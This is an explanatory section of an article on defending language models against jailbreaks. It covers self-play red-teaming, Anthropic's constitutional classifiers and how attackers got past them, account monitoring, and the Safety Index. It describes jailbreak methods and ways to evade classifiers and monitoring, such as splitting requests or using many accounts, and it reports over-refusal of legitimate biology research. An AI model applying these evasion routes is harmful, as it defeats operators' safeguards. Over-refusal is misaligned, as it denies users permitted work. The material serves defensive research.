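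## Defences outside the prompt: training, classifiers and monitoring

An attacker's text can counteract a rule in a prompt. Developers can also change the model's weights, have a separate program check each conversation, or monitor an account's activity over time. These defences can still fail, as trained models and filters did in the retest of 12 published defences. Developers got better results when they trained models against attackers that kept improving, or tested their classifiers with hundreds of thousands of attempted attacks.

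### Turning a loop's output into training data

A finished loop leaves a record of prompts, answers and scores. A developer can take the prompts that drew harmful answers, pair each with the response the model should have given, and fine-tune the model on the pairs. Reinforcement learning needs only the prompts, because the model writes new answers during training and a scoring program rewards the good ones. The developer can also use the record to correct mistaken refusals. If the model refuses a question about how to kill a Python process but answers a reworded version, the developer can pair the original question with that answer.

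In an early design, *Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Language Models* (O'Neill, Miller and colleagues, 2023), GPT-3.5 wrote prompts and ada, a much weaker model, classified each one as problematic or acceptable. The researchers called ada the judge, but it was also the model under attack, because GPT-3.5 succeeded when people considered a prompt problematic and ada did not. After each round, they fine-tuned ada on all the prompts so far, with labels from people. GPT-3.5's weights did not change, and it improved only because its input included more of the prompts that had fooled ada.

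The training set began with 150 hand-picked prompts, half problematic and half contentious but acceptable, and five rounds of the contest added 250 more. On a separate test set, ada's accuracy was 44% before any training, 80% after training on the first 150 prompts and 98% after the five rounds. GPT-4 scored 85% without special training. A comparison with 250 labelled prompts from another source would have shown how much of the rise from 80% to 98% came from the contest and how much from having more data.

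O'Neill and colleagues chose the test prompts the same way as the first 150, so the result doesn't show that ada could recognise new kinds of attack. They also found that GPT-3.5's prompts lacked variety, possibly because it kept returning to types that had already worked. Ada sorted prompts but didn't answer them, so the method produced a filter rather than a model that refuses.

### Training the generator and target together

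Later designs update both roles by reinforcement learning, so that each improvement in one gives the other something new to learn. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) describes a simple way to set the rewards. A judge scores the target's answer from 1 (a refusal or safe redirection) to 5 (full compliance with a forbidden request), and the generator receives

(score − 1) / 4.

The target receives the remainder, so a score of 3 gives each side 0.5. This makes the game zero-sum. If the rewards depended on this score alone, the target would do best to refuse everything.

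*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* adds harmless requests to prevent this. In its method, Self-RedTeam, one model plays both generator and target. The generator rewrites a harmful or harmless request, and the target answers the rewrite without seeing the generator's reasoning. The target gains reward for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and the generator gains reward when the target gets either wrong. The generator loses reward if its rewrite turns a harmful request into a harmless one, or the reverse.

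The researchers prove that a simplified version of this game is safe at equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. Suppose a scoring model gives harmful answers a negative score and plain refusals zero. The target can always refuse, so its average score at equilibrium is at least zero. No prompt can draw a negative score at that point, because the generator could gain by switching to it. The proof covers only what the scoring model recognises as harmful, and real training may never reach an equilibrium.

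On WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests, Qwen2.5-14B gave harmful answers 74% of the time before this training. Training against a fixed set of prompts lowered the rate to 51%, and self-play lowered it to 37%. The researchers also tested attack methods that were not used in training. PAIR's success rate fell from 22% to 11%, but X-Teaming's, which plans a whole conversation, fell only from 76% to 66%. The model had trained against single rewritten prompts, which are much closer to PAIR's attacks than to X-Teaming's.

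Self-play also made the generator's attacks more varied. A generator trained against a fixed target used the same tactic in 86% of its attacks, while no tactic made up more than 30% of the attacks from the generator trained through self-play.

### Separate models and the cost in refusals

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) argue against using one model as both generator and target, because a model that can write harmful attacks when asked is already unsafe. They also reject a zero-sum game, because a generator that wins whenever the target does badly can win by making the target produce gibberish.

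Their method, AdvGame, trains two models with more specific goals. For a harmful request, the generator is trained to make the target comply, and the target is trained to redirect the user to safe information on a related subject. For a harmless request, the generator is trained to provoke that redirection, and the target is trained to help. The generator can't win with a rewrite that changes the meaning of the original request. A judge compares two responses and picks the better one, which Paulus and colleagues consider more reliable than scoring each response separately.

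They then attacked the trained models with PAIR, TAP and GCG, none of which they had used in training. PAIR and TAP produce readable prompts, while GCG, which needs access to the model's weights, often produces unreadable text. This table gives the attacks' success rates and the share of harmless prompts that the models answered.

| Target | PAIR | TAP | GCG | Harmless WildJailbreak prompts answered | Safe XSTest questions answered |
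|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 45.0% | 48.8% | 61.6% | 100% | 82.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after AdvGame | 7.2% | 10.0% | 25.3% | 94.4% | 81.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 42.5% | 49.0% | 42.8% | 98.8% | 84.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after AdvGame | 9.1% | 12.8% | 24.4% | 69.9% | 88.0% |

The gains against PAIR and TAP were much larger than Self-RedTeam's and extended to attacks that adapt to the trained model. Protection against GCG was weaker, as the researchers expected, because their generator wrote only natural language.

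After the training, Llama refused many more of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts but slightly fewer of XSTest's safe questions. WildJailbreak's prompts imitate the style of attacks, while XSTest's are plain questions with alarming words. Llama may therefore have learned to treat the style itself as a sign of harm, in which case training replaced one kind of refusal marker with another. A developer who checked only XSTest would have missed the increase in refusals.

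How often a model refuses harmless requests also depends on details of the training. The Self-RedTeam paper reports that Llama still answered 94% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts after training, but only 53% when the model could not reason privately before replying. When Paulus and colleagues trained Llama with Self-RedTeam's public code, it answered 73%. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026) uses self-play to defend against harmful requests that an attacker has split across several turns. It reports refusals of harmless requests alongside the attack success rate, because a fall in that rate may only mean that the model refuses more of everything.

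Training the generator made AdvGame more effective, but the quality of the judge's feedback and the stability of the training mattered more. The full method reduced harmful answers to WildJailbreak's disguised requests from 70% to 8.5% on Qwen. The figure was 16.6% when the generator didn't improve during training, 30.8% when the judge scored responses one at a time, and 49.5% when the researchers stopped using a running average of recent weights to generate the training examples.

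### Self-play on a commercial model

OpenAI has used self-play on a far larger scale. *GPT-Red* describes an attacker trained with about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model. OpenAI then used the attacks it generated to train GPT-5.6. Most of this work concerned prompt injection, and the attacker was trained less on getting past refusals of harmful requests.

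Several tests used material that was not in GPT-5.6's training. The researchers ranked one set of attacks by strength, trained on the weaker half and tested on the stronger half. They also held out whole datasets and all tasks in which an agent writes software. GPT-5.6 resisted between 50% and 89% of the attacks in these tests. In another set of unfamiliar scenarios, GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 and refine its attacks, but fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded. On one especially difficult category of attack, resistance rose from 5% for GPT-5.1 to 96% for GPT-5.6.

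The 4% figure probably makes GPT-5.6 look more robust than it is, because GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, while GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. A new attacker trained against GPT-5.6 would be a harder test. The researchers say robustness is far from solved, and they plan to keep training both the attacker and the target models.

Early versions of the attacker trained against a single target and tended to settle on one narrow class of attacks. When one of these versions trained against nine targets, its attacks on one target often failed on the others, which suggests that it had learned to look for each target's particular weakness.

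### Classifiers that read the conversation

A separate guardrail classifier estimates how likely a conversation is to contain forbidden material, and software stops the exchange if the estimate is too high. An attack then has to get a harmful answer from the target model and also keep the classifier's estimate low.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's first system of this kind, designed to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its "constitution" lists forbidden subjects, such as how to acquire restricted chemicals, and permitted ones, such as school chemistry. A model without safety training writes requests and answers on both kinds of subject. Other programs translate, paraphrase and disguise this material, and a language model adds new attacks based on descriptions of known techniques.

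Sharma and colleagues trained two classifiers on the results. The first reads the user's input. The second reads the answer as the model writes it and, after each word or part of a word, predicts whether the complete answer will be harmful, so it can stop an answer before it is finished. The training data also included many harmless examples, because a classifier trained mainly on attacks would block too much.

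To test a prototype, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, an approach that works on the great majority of questions in a subject. According to Anthropic, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. Nobody obtained all ten answers with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. One report seemed to show a success, but a software error outside the classifier had let the model continue for up to 128 tokens (words or parts of words) after the classifier flagged the answer.

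The prototype refused too many harmless requests for ordinary use, so Sharma and colleagues built a second version. In automated tests, the model refused over 95% of attacks with the new classifiers and 14% without classifiers. The second version raised the refusal rate on Anthropic's real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The 3,000 hours of human attacks tested the prototype, which was stricter than the second version.

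The Decoder reports that Anthropic then opened a demonstration to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025. Of the 339 people who took part, four got past all eight levels, and one of them found a universal jailbreak.

### Cheaper classifiers and their failures

The first system's structural weakness was that each classifier saw only half of the exchange. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found attacks that scattered a request through harmless material, and others that produced answers whose meaning was clear only beside the question. Two such attacks reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other, so an attacker who succeeded would get worse answers. But the difference between the two suggests that someone could find an attack that lowers accuracy less.

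Anthropic's replacement is an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. This worked but increased compute by half. The researchers then added a first classifier that uses less compute. It checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the exchange classifier. Because it never refuses anything itself, it can be oversensitive without annoying users.

In the newest version, the first stage is a probe that reads the guarded model's own internal state. The model has already computed these numbers to write its answer, so checking them costs almost nothing. The probe averages its scores over several tokens, since one odd word might otherwise stop a harmless answer. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the system combines their scores:

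final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

The two make less similar mistakes than a pair of ordinary classifiers do, so the combination catches attacks that either might miss.

This table compares four versions. A high-risk failure is an attack that gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Costs are relative to the first row.

| System | Attack attempts | High-risk failures | Production traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
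|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The cost certainly fell. It is less certain that security improved, because there were so few failures. If the newest system were no safer per attempt than the oldest, there would still be about a 15% chance of seeing at most one failure in 198,000 attempts. The researchers also changed the questions and rewards between some of the tests.

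Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the newest system. They found one high-risk failure, which took 30 hours to find, and no universal jailbreak. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in the two-stage system's paid trial either, but experts outside the trial later did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A prompting loop is also an automated tool, so the human trials alone don't show how well the newest system would withstand one.

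These failure rates aren't directly comparable with the much higher ones for the filters in the retest of 12 defences. In that retest, an attacker needed only one success per scenario and could see the filter's confidence score. Here, a single attack had to work on most of the questions. An attacker who wanted only one answer might succeed much more often than the rates in the table would imply.

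### Who receives the false refusals

Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% in the first paper. The oldest system in their table refused 0.073% of requests, so the improvement over that version is much smaller. The newest system stops 500 of every million requests, and some of those may be real attempts to get forbidden material, so the rate of false refusals could be lower than 0.05%.

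A refusal rate averaged over all traffic is a poor measure of how often the most affected users are refused, because most users never ask about pathogens, while a biologist may do so all day. In *RefusalBench*, the odds of a refusal on biology research prompts were about 21 times as high through Anthropic's service as through other providers'. Almost all of Anthropic's refusals carried the same policy code. *RefusalBench* therefore attributes the effect to the way users reach the models, which can include separate filters, rather than to the models' weights. Such refusals have a different source from the over-refusal that safety training causes, and retraining the model would not remove them.

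### The trail that a loop leaves

Even when a classifier misses an attack, the operator can still have useful evidence, because most of a loop's attempts fail. For the Python question, the operator's records would show one account asking, within a few minutes, how to kill, stop, end and terminate a process, and being refused most times. Together these questions show somebody searching for a wording that works, even though each might look innocent alone.

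Software can group an account's requests by meaning and count how many the model or classifier refused. Suppose an operator reviews any account with at least three refusals in 100 requests. If ordinary users get refusals at random, at the newest classifier's rate of 0.05%, only about one in 50,000 of them would reach three. A loop whose attempts are mostly refused would reach three within a few requests.

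Some legitimate users get refused more often than others, though. The biologist might reach three refusals in a morning, and so might a novelist who writes about crime. An automatic ban would punish the people whose requests the classifier already wrongly blocks most often. A human reviewer can look at the whole series of requests and judge whether it resembles someone's work or repeated attempts at one forbidden answer. But review reduces users' privacy, since the operator has to keep their conversations and let staff read them.

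Limiting the number of attempts makes an imperfect defence much more useful, even though each attempt is as likely to succeed as before. In the earlier example, an attacker had 200 attempts, each with a 2% chance of success. A limit of 20 attempts lowers the chance of at least one success from 98% to 33%, and closing the account after three refusals lowers it to 6%.

The limit has to apply to each person, not just each account. At 100 requests a day, one account would need more than five years to make the 198,000 attempts in the test of Anthropic's newest system, but a hundred accounts would need only 20 days. Operators can make it harder to use many accounts by verifying identities or payment details and by looking for the same pattern across accounts. They can't stop an attacker from developing prompts on another model first, although Jain and colleagues' replays suggest that most such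 prompts would fail.

Some attacks also produce fewer warning signs. Franco found that most of TAP's successes against Anthropic models came within the first one or two refinements, which may be too early for a review. In Hagendorff and colleagues' conversations, the targets refused in only 13% of their replies to Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a count of refusals would have missed much of the attack. An operator would have to follow the direction of the whole conversation. Even this isn't enough if an attacker splits a request into harmless-looking parts and spreads them over several conversations, because the harm appears only when someone puts the answers together.

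*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, compares four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend on a reliable jailbreak. This measure is better than a success rate for evaluating monitoring, because account reviews and rate limits rarely make an attack impossible, but each closed account makes it more expensive.

### Models that anyone can download

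None of this protects an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to run. An attacker with a copy needs no account, and no operator sees the failed attempts. A developer can publish a classifier alongside the model, but the attacker doesn't have to run it. A company that hosts the same model can monitor its own customers, but a determined attacker will run their own copy instead.

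Training is the only defence that comes with the weights, and an attacker can undo it. Paulus and colleagues tested a public version of Llama-3.1-8B after someone had removed its refusals. It gave harmful answers to 64.5% of HarmBench's prepared attacks, compared with 25% for the original, while its score on a general knowledge exam fell only from 69% to 65.5%. Self-play training of the original would not help against someone who alters the weights afterwards.

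Safety training can also fail without any change to the weights. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that this open-weight model complied with 0.3% of harmful requests when asked directly, but with up to 99.4% when attacked.

### What the Safety Index compares

The most recent broad comparison of models' refusals is the Safety Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis launched on 1 December 2026. It combines four public tests with a new one that applies common attack techniques (Artificial Analysis, *Toward a safer future*, 2026). The score averages the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless requests it answers, with more weight on the refusals. A model that refused everything would therefore lose marks. The first version covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, and leaves out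 matters of judgement such as bias.

Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their makers' own services and runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers, to imitate what a motivated person could do with each. The difference in treatment is fair for that purpose, because such a person can leave the classifiers off an open model but can't remove them from a company's service.

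The same choice makes the index a poor guide to which developer trains its models better. Suppose a proprietary model refuses 80% of harmful requests by itself and a classifier stops three-quarters of the rest, so the service refuses 95%. An open model that refuses 85% would rank lower on refusals, although its training was more effective. A business that planned to run the open model behind its own classifier would also learn little from this ranking about how the combination would perform. It would have to test the two together, and include harmless requests from its own field.

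The index also measures individual requests, so it does not reflect whether a company notices an attacker's earlier failures and closes the account. A high score does not mean that a model can resist a loop that adapts over hundreds of attempts. Artificial Analysis calls this version a starting point and plans to add more sophisticated attacks.
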